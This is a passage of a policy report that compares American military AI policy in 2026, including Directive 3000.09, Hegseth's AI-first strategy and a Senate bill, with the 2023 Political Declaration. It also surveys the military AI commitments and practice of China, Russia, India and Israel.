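In 2023 American military policy closely matched the Political Declaration, since the same administration had produced both. They have matched less closely since January 2026, when the Pentagon made speed its first priority in adopting AI. Several of the Pentagon's published orders are in tension with the declaration, but the military could follow them and still comply with it, so the orders don't by themselves prove that its practice departs from the declaration.

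### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). Kathleen Hicks, who held the same post under Joe Biden, signed a revision in January 2023. An official quoted by the Department of Defense called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". In February 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration in The Hague.

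The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't define "appropriate", and American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reads the standard as letting an operator give up constant control, as long as the people who authorise and operate the weapon follow the law of war, safety rules and doctrine. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reads it more strictly and says commanders should remain able to understand a system, intervene and override it. A drone that keeps searching for targets after the enemy has jammed its radio link could meet the standard under the first reading but not the second.

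The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. When the 2023 revision came out, Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who worked on it, as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Some leaders in the department had treated the approval process as a barrier to building such weapons at all, and Lawfare describes the revision mainly as an attempt to clear up this kind of confusion.

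Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has actively taken part in using armed drones. It also urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. But DefenseScoop (2023) reported in October that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through review. Outsiders therefore do not know whether any weapon has ever failed.

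Even in 2023, the directive could implement only part of the Political Declaration, which covers both cyber systems and software that proposes targets to an officer. The revised directive excludes cyber systems (DefenseScoop, 2023) and was written for weapons rather than targeting software. For those uses, the Pentagon relied on broader policies, such as its ethical principles for AI.

The directive matters a great deal because how autonomous a weapon is often depends on policy. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission while an operator only supervises. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The armed forces could turn such a drone into an autonomous weapon by changing their instructions, without buying new hardware.

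### The strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of Defense, which has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025. The department plans to become an "AI-first" fighting force, starting with seven projects (Department of War, 2026).

Two of the seven concern combat most directly. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find, test and scale up new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. Of the rest, Ender's Foundry works on simulations, Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant applies AI to deterrence. GenAI.mil offers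 leading commercial models to three million military and civilian staff, and Enterprise Agents automates administrative work.

Hegseth did not specify which kind of agent he had in mind, and "execution" could mean very different things. An agent might pass an order for a strike that an officer has approved to the nearest launcher. It might also choose the target and give the order itself, which would make it part of an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive's definition already supports this view, because it depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, but that people still apply it to the drone or missile and overlook the software giving the orders. The paper recommends that the Pentagon state explicitly that such software counts.

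He also changed how the department buys and approves AI. Its Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange deliveries so that the forces can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. If a headquarters uses a model to sort reports about possible targets, and the developer releases a new version on 1 March, the headquarters should be able to switch by the end of the month. Engineers could rerun automated tests in that time, but they would struggle to organise an exercise that shows whether tired analysts notice the new version's mistakes, which may differ from the old one's. However, the order requires only the ability to deploy quickly and does not force a unit to switch before it is ready.

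Another order is to eliminate "blockers", but its wording is ambiguous. Hegseth wrote of blockers "to" data sharing, testing and certification, contracting and hiring, which could mean removing whatever slows testing down. But he ended the list with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing and certification are such policies too. Most readers have taken it the second way, and Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's briefing for contractors, predicts less time for testing under either reading. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute.

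Department officials also had 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid any legal use.

The strategy's most quoted line is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth didn't define "alignment". In AI research it means alignment with human intent, which the United States and others had worried about at Bletchley. Elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" to describe policies that agree with one another, so he may have meant poor coordination between departments. The technical meaning seems more likely in a passage about how fast to field AI.

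### The strategy beside the declaration

The table sets the main directives beside the measures of the Political Declaration that they affect.

| Strategy, January 2026 | Political Declaration, 2023 | Comparison | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Network, reaching to "kill chain execution" | Explicit, well-defined uses; ability to switch off a system that misbehaves | Impossible to tell | The memo gives no limits on what the agents may do |
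| Swarm Forge | Rigorous testing within defined uses | Impossible to tell | Trials with combat units can expose faults, but the memo sets no safety standard for them |
| Latest models deployable within 30 days | Testing throughout a system's service | In tension | Every new version needs new tests |
| Board that can waive non-statutory requirements | Legal reviews and testing | In tension | Most of these safeguards are department policy, not statute |
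| "Any lawful use" contracts | Steps to ensure lawful use | Consistent | The clause permits only what the law allows |
| One accountable leader per project, with monthly reports to the deputy secretary | Senior oversight of high-consequence uses | Consistent | Senior officials are involved, though the reports focus on speed |
| Commercial models for three million staff | Training in a system's limits | Impossible to tell | The memo orders wide access but no training for users |
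| "Objectivity" benchmarks and no "ideological tuning" | Minimising unintended bias | Impossible to tell | A political slant and a tendency to misidentify targets are different faults |
| Data catalogues and documented interfaces | Auditable data sources and design | Consistent | Auditors could use both |
| Accepting the risks of "imperfect alignment" | Detecting and correcting unintended behaviour | In tension | Speed comes before fixing such behaviour |

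The department could ease the tension over testing by testing faster. Hegseth called for continuous experiments in the field, with feedback "within days not years", which would produce evidence about how systems perform. But he also ordered that future funding depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. A program that analysts use heavily because they trust it too much would do well on usage, even though the declaration asks states to train people not to trust systems too much.

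The strategy leaves the statutes in place, and no Pentagon board can waive the law of war. Directive 3000.09 also stayed in force. Hegseth didn't name it, but he told the digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo. But the law of war doesn't specify how many test runs a targeting program needs or who must approve a new version. Those details are in department policy, which the board can waive. On paper, the board can waive Directive 3000.09 and even legal reviews of new weapons, which the United States conducts under its own policy. Waiving a legal review would be hard to defend, because the weapon would still have to be lawful.

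Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* criticized Hegseth for omitting any mention of ethical use and warned that commanders might interpret "meaningful human control" differently or ignore it. The Pentagon's phrase is "human judgment", but the same concern applies. The article also noted that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy had pushed for rapid adoption of commercial models, so the change in 2026 is partly one of tone, although the waiver board and the contract clause are substantive changes.

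### A presidential memorandum and an uncertain rewrite

Donald Trump's instructions to the armed forces are closer to the Political Declaration than Hegseth's are. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, requires military and intelligence agencies to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. It also requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and gave the agencies 120 days to produce standard methods for them and a curriculum to train staff in AI's capabilities and limits. Commanders remain accountable for the use of AI within the law.

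Trump also ordered agencies to adopt AI faster, remove "unnecessary barriers" and end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. In Freedberg's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026), two former Pentagon officials said the contract provision came out of the dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The memorandum rescinded Biden's 2024 instructions on AI in national security. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. EPIC was mainly concerned with surveillance and data, which the military declarations hardly address.

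The key provision for autonomous weapons required Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon had gone ten years between major revisions. An annual review makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, and Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a policy on AI may be outdated within six months. However, a rule that may change every year gives other governments less assurance.

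Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump's order to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks of such a quick rewrite. His arguments, published in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), largely concerned American military interests. Under the existing rules, he wrote, autonomous weapons must work as intended, stay within geographical limits, allow for termination and resist manipulation. He warned that if the Pentagon weakened these rules, its weapons might hit American or allied troops, and a country that hosts American bases might close them after an accident. He added that an enemy who knew this could trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an accident.

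Others wanted the rewrite to settle questions that the 2023 text had left open. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent after a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose, and how far the commander is responsible if they hit something else. AI agents that plan and carry out several steps are just as hard to classify under the directive.

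The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article from the week of the deadline, still treated the revision as pending. It is unclear whether Hegseth has issued one since. Until he publishes a new text, outsiders cannot tell whether it keeps the phrase about human judgment or the two senior reviews.

### More drones, fewer testers

The administration's priorities are clearer from its spending plans. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over the Pentagon's effort to buy drones in large numbers, started in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked Congress for about $54 billion for the group, about 240 times as much. Congress may appropriate less, and the declaration doesn't limit how many autonomous systems a state may buy. But each new type has to go through the reviews and tests that the declaration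 recommends.

The Pentagon's capacity for testing may shrink at the same time. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and the administration's latest request would cut its budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The armed services and contractors also run tests, so testing would continue, but the cut would weaken the office that checks their results. This proposal is harder to reconcile with "rigorous" testing than anything else the administration has published.

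Hegseth has also been reorganising the forces that will use the drones. In July he ordered a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). According to an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should be able to begin operations by 1 October.

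*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) explains that a new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. According to the memo, if legislation doesn't come, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The memo describes the mission as building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to destroy a drone than the drone cost. Having one commander responsible for autonomous warfare could make it easier to provide the senior oversight that the declaration recommends. The mission statement does not mention human judgment, which may be too much to expect of one sentence, but it also gives the commander no reason to slow down for it.

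### What Congress could add

The Senate Armed Services Committee took the declaration's measures more seriously than the Pentagon had. The draft defence bill it finished on 10 June would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, a fail-safe that restores manual control, enough data for operators to monitor what is happening, and records of how the system selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses.

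The bill would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into statute, which the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI in nuclear targeting, which Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. NOTUS reports that the bill would also bar the armed forces from using AI to plan attacks without human judgment, so it would cover some of the decision support that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Like the directive, the draft doesn't specify how much thought a person must give to each decision.

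These provisions did not come from opponents of autonomous weapons. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its Republican majority accepted a text based largely on a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. In June the text had yet to reach the Senate floor, and both houses must agree on a defence bill before it can become law. If the provisions become law, they will make much of the United States' own political declaration binding on its forces. Congress and American inspectors could then enforce those commitments, though other governments still could not.

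### The UN vote and A Coruña

The administration has been blunter abroad. In November 2025 it opposed the resolution that convened the three days of talks on military AI in Geneva, although the United States had supported a similar text a year earlier (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States delegation promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It argued that the resolution risked starting a process that would impose "centralized control" over the technology and American forces, and that letting the UN decide the future of AI would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

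The delegation's objection is about where such talks lead, since three days of talks are themselves far from centralised control. That concern is reasonable. The Geneva process on autonomous weapons also began with experts exchanging views, and by November 2026 a majority of the governments there wanted to negotiate a treaty.

The delegation also argued that the United States needed no guidance because it was already the "gold standard", citing Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Two months later Hegseth ordered his officials to bring all AI guidance into line with a strategy that put speed first, and five months after that Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. The argument that national policy makes international commitments unnecessary depends on that policy staying roughly the same.

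These reasons only partly explain why the United States did not endorse the A Coruña document in February 2026. In New York its delegation had welcomed talks "outside the UN", which would include REAIM. One reason was probably the general American hostility to global governance of AI, which the head of the delegation in New Delhi expressed two weeks later. Another may have been the content, since states at A Coruña recommended a training phase before operational use and testing requirements in procurement rules less than a month after Hegseth had told his department to remove whatever slowed down fielding. This is an inference from the dates and the texts, and a new administration may simply not have wanted to endorse a series of documents that its predecessor had supported.

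It is harder to establish whether the United States still supports the Political Declaration. Its delegation in New York didn't mention the declaration when listing American achievements in military AI. That is weak evidence that support has ended, since the statement was short and the administration may not want to advertise a Biden-era initiative. A government can also let a political declaration lapse without a formal act, by no longer hosting meetings or reporting on its actions. As long as the United States does not disown the text, it is fair to hold American policy to it.

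### How much speed costs

The administration's first argument is that military AI is a race. Neither Hegseth's strategy nor Trump's memorandum names China, but it is the obvious rival. According to the memorandum, competitors are already using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". An army that delays a useful system for a year of tests may fight that year with a worse one, and its soldiers and nearby civilians may be harmed as a result. CSIS, which broadly supports faster adoption, argues that Russia is fielding autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, and that the United States cannot match this by deliberating. CSIS also supports sending machines into danger instead of people, citing the rescue of a two-person American F-15E crew shot down by Iran in April 2026, which involved 155 aircraft.

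The second argument is that existing law is enough. A defence official told NOTUS that responsibility for any AI tool lies with its human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Every military declaration includes that principle. The official also claimed that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive allows fully autonomous weapons once they have passed review. The claim may still describe American practice, since Just Security knows of no reports that the United States has deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons.

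Critics can accept that there is a race and still doubt that safety checks are what holds the United States back. CSIS's own account supports them. CSIS attributes slow progress mostly to armed services that build competing systems and to grand designs that take years to reach the soldiers who need them. It also calls for systematic evaluation after each mission, so that the forces learn where an autonomous system fails. If CSIS is right about the causes, the Pentagon could speed up considerably without waiving any tests.

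Horowitz, who no longer works at the Pentagon, is less worried than Gallego about the rewrite because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders do have a reason to insist, since none of them wants a drone that might attack their own troops. That incentive is weaker when the errors harm civilians. A unit will soon notice that its software keeps missing tanks, but it may take months to learn that the software has mistaken civilians for fighters, and it may never find out if nobody keeps records or investigates.

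## What do China, Russia, India and Israel promise, and what do they build?

China, Russia, India and Israel have promised less about military AI than the United States has, and they publish less about what they build. All four endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which contains nothing about armed forces. Of the four, only China has endorsed a REAIM document (the first), and only Israel has endorsed the Political Declaration. Most of the gaps here therefore come from declarations that these states have not endorsed.

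China, Russia, India and Israel have all accepted the CCW expert group's 2019 principle that humans, not machines, are responsible for the use of weapons. Bruun and colleagues count this among the few points of consensus after a decade of talks, and any of the four could have blocked it. But the principle demands little, because a state could satisfy it by naming an officer who answers for a drone's attacks, even if the officer had little or no control over them.

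| State | Military AI declaration endorsed | UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | Abstained | Endorsement |
| Russia | None known | Against | Endorsement |
| India | None known | For | Endorsement |
| Israel | Political Declaration, 2023 | Against | Practice, if the facts bear it out |

### China

China has written more about the governance of military AI than the other three. Its government issued a position paper on the subject (China, 2021) two years before the Bletchley summit, and in October 2023 it launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which also touches on military use. Its fullest recent statement is a November 2025 white paper on arms control. In the Foreign Ministry's English text, the government asks "all countries, especially major countries" to be prudent and responsible in developing and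 using military AI. It also says that people should take ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control.

On its face, this wording is stronger than the American one, which requires only appropriate levels of human judgment. But the control is meant "to prevent unauthorized actions", which suggests that the main worry is a weapon acting without its commanders' approval. That purpose does not cover a drone that attacks every vehicle in a valley on a general's orders. The white paper addresses the lawfulness of such an order separately, by requiring military AI to comply with humanitarian law. In a working paper for the CCW's members, China (2025) added that armed forces should try to minimise collateral casualties.

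China has called some autonomous weapons unacceptable, but its definition of them covers very few weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva expert group, it listed five basic characteristics: they are lethal, they operate without human control throughout a task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of circumstances or target, and they learn in ways that go beyond what people expected. Analysts usually read the list as requiring all five. On that reading, a weapon with an off switch would fall outside the definition. Hardly any commander would want a weapon with all five characteristics, so a ban would restrict armies very little.

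The same paper described acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time. If an enemy jams a drone's radio link and the drone goes on searching for tanks, its operator can no longer suspend it, even if it has an off switch. The drone then isn't clearly acceptable, but it doesn't have all the features of an unacceptable weapon either. Many of the weapons that armies want most for a war with heavy jamming would fall between China's two categories, which don't settle how to treat them. However, China left its list of characteristics open to additions, and a narrow ban is easier to agree on by consensus than a broad one.

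China also wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the expert group's definition. According to Bruun and colleagues, so did Russia, Israel and the United States, while most other governments opposed keeping it.

The white paper indirectly explains China's absence from the later REAIM documents. It says that rules and codes of conduct drawn up by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universally accepted norms. It calls for the UN to lead and for developing countries to have a larger say, and it opposes "deliberately created sci-tech barriers", presumably a reference to American export controls. Because China cannot freely buy advanced chips, it has some reason to suspect that its rivals' rules on responsible AI will serve those rivals' interests.

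The complaint about blocs doesn't fully explain China's record. Much the same group of countries organised the 2023 summit, whose document China endorsed. China also abstained on the UN's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, in a forum that includes every member state. It seems to prefer the CCW, which it calls the most appropriate place for the subject and where it can block anything it dislikes. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, reads the white paper as an attempt to shape new security norms while being selective about transparency.

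Real anxiety probably also plays some part in China's diplomacy. Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* describes growing concern in Beijing about "cross-domain entanglement", in which new technologies blur older boundaries in warfare. For instance, software that searches satellite images for conventional missile launchers might also find nuclear ones, and the country being watched could not tell which its rival was looking for.

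The white paper also declares that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". In the same sentence, it says that China "advances its military intelligence". The phrase appears to translate the Chinese term that foreign analysts usually render as "intelligentization", the adoption of AI throughout the armed forces, and does not refer to spying.

Chinese military theorists treat intelligentised warfare as the third stage of modernisation, after mechanisation (engines and armour) and informatisation (networks and precision weapons). The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi told the Communist Party's congress to speed up work on unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. In an intelligentised war, AI would combine reports from many sensors, suggest plans and coordinate unmanned vehicles, so that commanders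 could act before the enemy understood what was happening. This is hard to reconcile with the promise of human control, because if victory depends on deciding faster, the time officers spend checking the AI's proposals makes winning less likely.

China's military equipment has become easier to see. China displayed uncrewed aircraft, large underwater drones and ground robots at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. The following month, Reuters reported, based on procurement records, patents and research papers, that Chinese military bodies were seeking systems that use models from the company DeepSeek. It also described a vehicle from Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, that could reportedly perform combat support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Chinese troops brought robot dogs with rifles on their backs to exercises with Cambodia in 2024, although such robots may be no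 more autonomous than a remote-controlled car.

Procurement records are the most useful of these sources. A unit that invites bids has to tell suppliers what it wants, and it isn't writing to impress foreigners. But a tender shows only an intention, a contract award doesn't show that the product works, and the most secret purchases never appear in the records. Parades are much weaker evidence, since a drone on the back of a truck reveals nothing about its software. Chinese specialists have been less confident than the displays suggest. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University surveyed Chinese military journals in 2024 and found authors who worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and untrustworthy AI.

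The Chinese government discloses little about its military AI. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, judged that detailed transparency "was never likely". He was writing mainly about nuclear forces, but the white paper's four paragraphs on military AI are no more informative. They name no system, testing standard or official in charge.

None of this proves a gap between China's promises and its practice. The Call to Action that China endorsed in 2023 is mostly acknowledgements and invitations, and an army can build drone swarms without contradicting any of them. China's pledge not to join an arms race is more specific, but a breach would be hard to prove because the government says it is only meeting its own defence needs, and states in an arms race say the same.

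### Russia

Russia has promised the least of the four and objected the most openly. It did not attend the Bletchley summit and has endorsed none of the REAIM texts. Its delegation explained its view of military AI at length in November 2025, before the UN's First Committee voted on the resolution that set up the Geneva talks. The speech is in an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

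His main complaint was that the resolution promoted "an exclusively Western approach" based on responsible use. Its sponsors wanted military AI to be human-centred, reliable and trustworthy, but he argued that humanitarian law contains no such criteria and that states had never agreed on them. He called the REAIM summits non-inclusive. He also considered it unacceptable to exaggerate the dangers, arguing that AI could make weapons more effective and reduce errors and miscalculation.

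The objection to "responsible use" is more than a Russian pretext. Mexico, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, also told the committee that states had not had the chance to agree on what "responsible" means. Mexico still voted for the resolution, though it complained that the text lacked clear language on human control. Russia treated the same vagueness as a reason to oppose the resolution.

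A program that reliably distinguished ambulances from troop carriers would save lives, and an army's refusal to use it would be hard to justify. But testing is needed to establish whether a given program can do this, and the declarations that Russia rejects call for such testing.

Some of the delegate's other objections were weaker. He doubted the value of three days of talks when states could discuss the subject in the UN Disarmament Commission "at no additional cost". The UN secretariat estimated that the talks would cost a little under $78,000, mostly for meeting services such as interpretation. His objection about procedure was stronger, because the resolution left unclear how states would approve a final report. He also opposed the participation of academics, companies and campaign groups. Russia returned to that issue a year later. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push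 for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that a dispute over observers' rights had disrupted the opening of the CCW's Review Conference, and Løvold adds that Russia blocked the agenda that day.

Russia's position on autonomous weapons has barely changed. According to United Nations records, its delegation announced a vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on them, in 2023, and it has opposed the later ones. It still argues, as it did at the Review Conference, that humanitarian law already covers such weapons. In its papers for the expert group, it has accepted that people should control them, but it wants each state to choose the form of control. One army might have an operator confirm every target, while another only programmes the limits of an attack in advance. Under Russia's position, both could count as human control, and no other government would be entitled to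 object.

In 2022 the Russian Defence Ministry approved a concept for developing and using weapons with AI and set up a department for the technology. It later submitted a version of the concept to the expert group in Geneva. The war in Ukraine has probably shaped Russian forces far more than this document has. Vladimir Putin said that Russia produced more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. In November 2025 an officer announced that Russia had formed a new branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, with its own command structure.

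These figures are evidence of how important unmanned weapons have become to Russia, but much weaker evidence of how autonomous those weapons are. Pilots steer most of the small drones in the war by watching a video feed. Both sides have a strong reason to change that, because jamming can cut the link to the pilot, and a drone that can finish its attack alone doesn't need the link. In November 2026 an Associated Press report cited activists who believed that armed forces had made limited use, in a few places, of drones capable of striking independently. It also described Russia and the United States as wanting fewer restrictions on developing AI weapons.

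Official Russian claims about new weapons need particular caution. The defence ministry promoted the Uran-9, an armed ground robot, as a success after trials in Syria, but in 2018 a researcher from one of its own institutes reported that the robot had repeatedly lost contact with its operators and had trouble firing on the move. Ukrainian investigators help check current claims by taking apart captured and crashed drones. A processor in the wreckage shows what a drone could compute, but not whether a person approved its last target. Ukraine also has an interest in emphasising the danger. Physical parts are still better evidence than a press release, because outside specialists can examine them.

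Russia's drone programme therefore falls almost entirely under the endorsement gap, because Russia never agreed to the declarations that cover these weapons. The one declaration it has recently endorsed, in New Delhi, leaves a coverage gap instead, because it does not cover them. Anyone accusing Russia of breaking its obligations has to rely on humanitarian law, the only standard Russia accepts.

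### India

India is willing to discuss limits on military AI, but it has stayed out of documents that smaller groups of countries wrote. It voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and for the one in 2025. In explaining the later vote, India (2025) thanked the sponsors for their efforts "to accommodate our concerns". It still prefers to discuss these weapons in the CCW, where it wants a balance between "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives".

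The same statement also covers landmines, and its position on them shows what India means by balance. India supports the eventual elimination of mines that target people, but has not joined the treaty that bans them. It accepted the CCW's milder rules on mines, which it praises for taking account of states' defence needs, "especially those with long borders". It has stopped exporting such mines, and says a complete ban would be much easier once other technology could do the same defensive job at an acceptable price. If India reasons the same way about autonomous weapons, it would accept rules on their use long before it accepted a ban, and it would first want to know how a ban would affect its defence of its borders with China and Pakistan.

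India also has a firm legal objection. It voted for the 2025 resolution on military AI but abstained on two paragraphs that mentioned human rights law. India (2025) said that humanitarian law governs armed conflict, where India "does not accept obligations arising out of international human rights law", including for new technologies. The difference matters for targeting. Humanitarian law generally lets a soldier attack an enemy fighter asleep in his barracks, whereas human rights law normally allows lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life. The International Court of Justice has held that human rights law continues to apply in war, though humanitarian law often determines what it requires. India's position is therefore contestable, but the United States and Russia raised similar objections in the same debate.

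This may help explain why India did not endorse the Pathways to Action in February 2026, since the document calls on states to comply with both bodies of law. Another likely reason is that India, like China, has a veto in Geneva but would not have had one over a summit text. Both explanations are inferences from what India said at the UN.

In the expert group, India, Japan and Singapore wanted a weapon to count as autonomous only if it identifies, selects and engages targets. They argued that a weapon has to identify a target before it can select one, and that a definition without identification might cover guided missiles, which nobody had set out to regulate. Most other governments thought that selection already includes identification. India was also uneasy about "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, because it was unclear whether the phrase would apply during design and deployment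 as well as use. This concern is reasonable, since engineers control a weapon by limiting what it can do and officers control it by deciding where to send it, and a rule requiring "control" should specify which of them it applies to.

India has a domestic framework for evaluating military AI, called Evaluating Trustworthy AI, which General Anil Chauhan, then the head of the armed forces, launched in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. These match much of the content of the Political Declaration's provisions on testing and bias. None of the five headings refers to human control or the law of war, although an evaluator could presumably raise both under safety. The framework is guidance for developers and evaluators and is not legally binding.

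India's Defence Ministry has run a dedicated agency for AI projects since 2019. In 2022 it presented 75 AI products, including unmanned systems, surveillance tools, translation software and logistics tools. They cover nearly every kind of military AI, and many are uncontroversial. The Indian Army has said that it used AI to combine and analyse intelligence during the four days of fighting with Pakistan in May 2025.

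Indian sources give more detail than Chinese ones about what exists, because the ministry names products and their makers, and members of parliament can ask about spending. But the ministry also wants to promote Indian arms manufacturers, and its announcements rarely include test results or the number of units using a product. The army's account of May 2025 is also uncertain, because outsiders couldn't confirm either side's claims about its performance.

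India mainly has an endorsement gap, and its position has been fairly consistent. It hosted a summit on access and development and kept defence out of the resulting text. It has avoided making any military promise beyond the general principle on responsibility, so it does not face a practice gap.

### Israel

Israel has made a more specific commitment than the other three by endorsing the Political Declaration, which contains ten measures and a promise to implement them. It also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the ministers' statement in Seoul. Yet in December 2025 it voted against both UN resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons. It had also voted in committee against the new resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to the list of votes in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

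Israel changed its vote on autonomous weapons alongside the United States, having abstained the year before. Bruun and colleagues cite wider tensions and the wording of the text among the likely reasons. Israel's delegation didn't explain its vote on military AI when the committee met, but in the same session it set out its views on cybersecurity, where the UN has also discussed new rules. It argued that states should first agree on how existing law applies, that there was "currently no need for any new legally binding instruments", and that decisions should be made by consensus to respect every state's interests.

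If Israel thinks the same way about AI, its votes don't contradict the Political Declaration. The declaration is voluntary, creates no new law and lets each government judge its own compliance, while a General Assembly resolution can start a process that Israel cannot stop. Israel also regularly loses UN votes by large margins, so it has more reason than most countries to fear rules that a majority writes and interprets.

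Israel has been less negative in the Geneva talks than its votes suggest. It wanted to keep the word "lethal", but at first it supported adding a sentence to make clear that a weapon capable of killing still counts when an army uses it without killing anyone. Like India, it had doubts about the phrase on human judgement and control.

The official account of how Israeli forces govern AI comes mainly from statements the military issued in 2024, in response to reports about its targeting in Gaza. The military described its systems as tools that help intelligence analysts gather and compare information. It said an analyst must independently examine each proposed target and verify that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own orders. It denied using AI to identify people as terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. Israel also says military lawyers review new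 weapons, although it has not joined the protocol that requires such reviews.

If soldiers follow these rules, they satisfy the measures on human responsibility and lawful use. But the Israeli military hasn't published the information that would show how well the checks work: how long an analyst normally spends on a target, how often analysts reject the software's proposals, and how the military measures errors after a strike. Under the Political Declaration, Israel promised to release "appropriate information" about its implementation, but a government at war can easily interpret that phrase to allow it to release very little.

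Israel has been building autonomous weapons for decades, including the radar-hunting Harpy, and its companies export them. In January 2025 the Defence Ministry created an AI and Autonomy Administration to bring together research and development for all the services. Officials said they expected future units to combine soldiers with autonomous systems. The declaration permits such units if the systems have defined uses, adequate tests and trained users.

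Outsiders know a good deal about Israeli practice, but much of it is hard to verify. Journalists have obtained detailed accounts from serving and former officers, who usually speak anonymously and may have seen only part of a system. The military disputes some of the most serious claims, and its censor can stop Israeli media from publishing security information. Manufacturers describe their products in detail, but they emphasize a weapon's most impressive mode, which a buyer may never use.

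The officers' accounts and the official one agree that a person checks each target, but disagree about how carefully. If the checks were cursory, Israel would have a practice gap under the measures on training and automation bias, and might also have breached its duty under humanitarian law to take precautions. Software logs and the analysts' records could largely settle the question, but only the Israeli authorities hold them.

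## How do the declarations' supporters carry them out at home?

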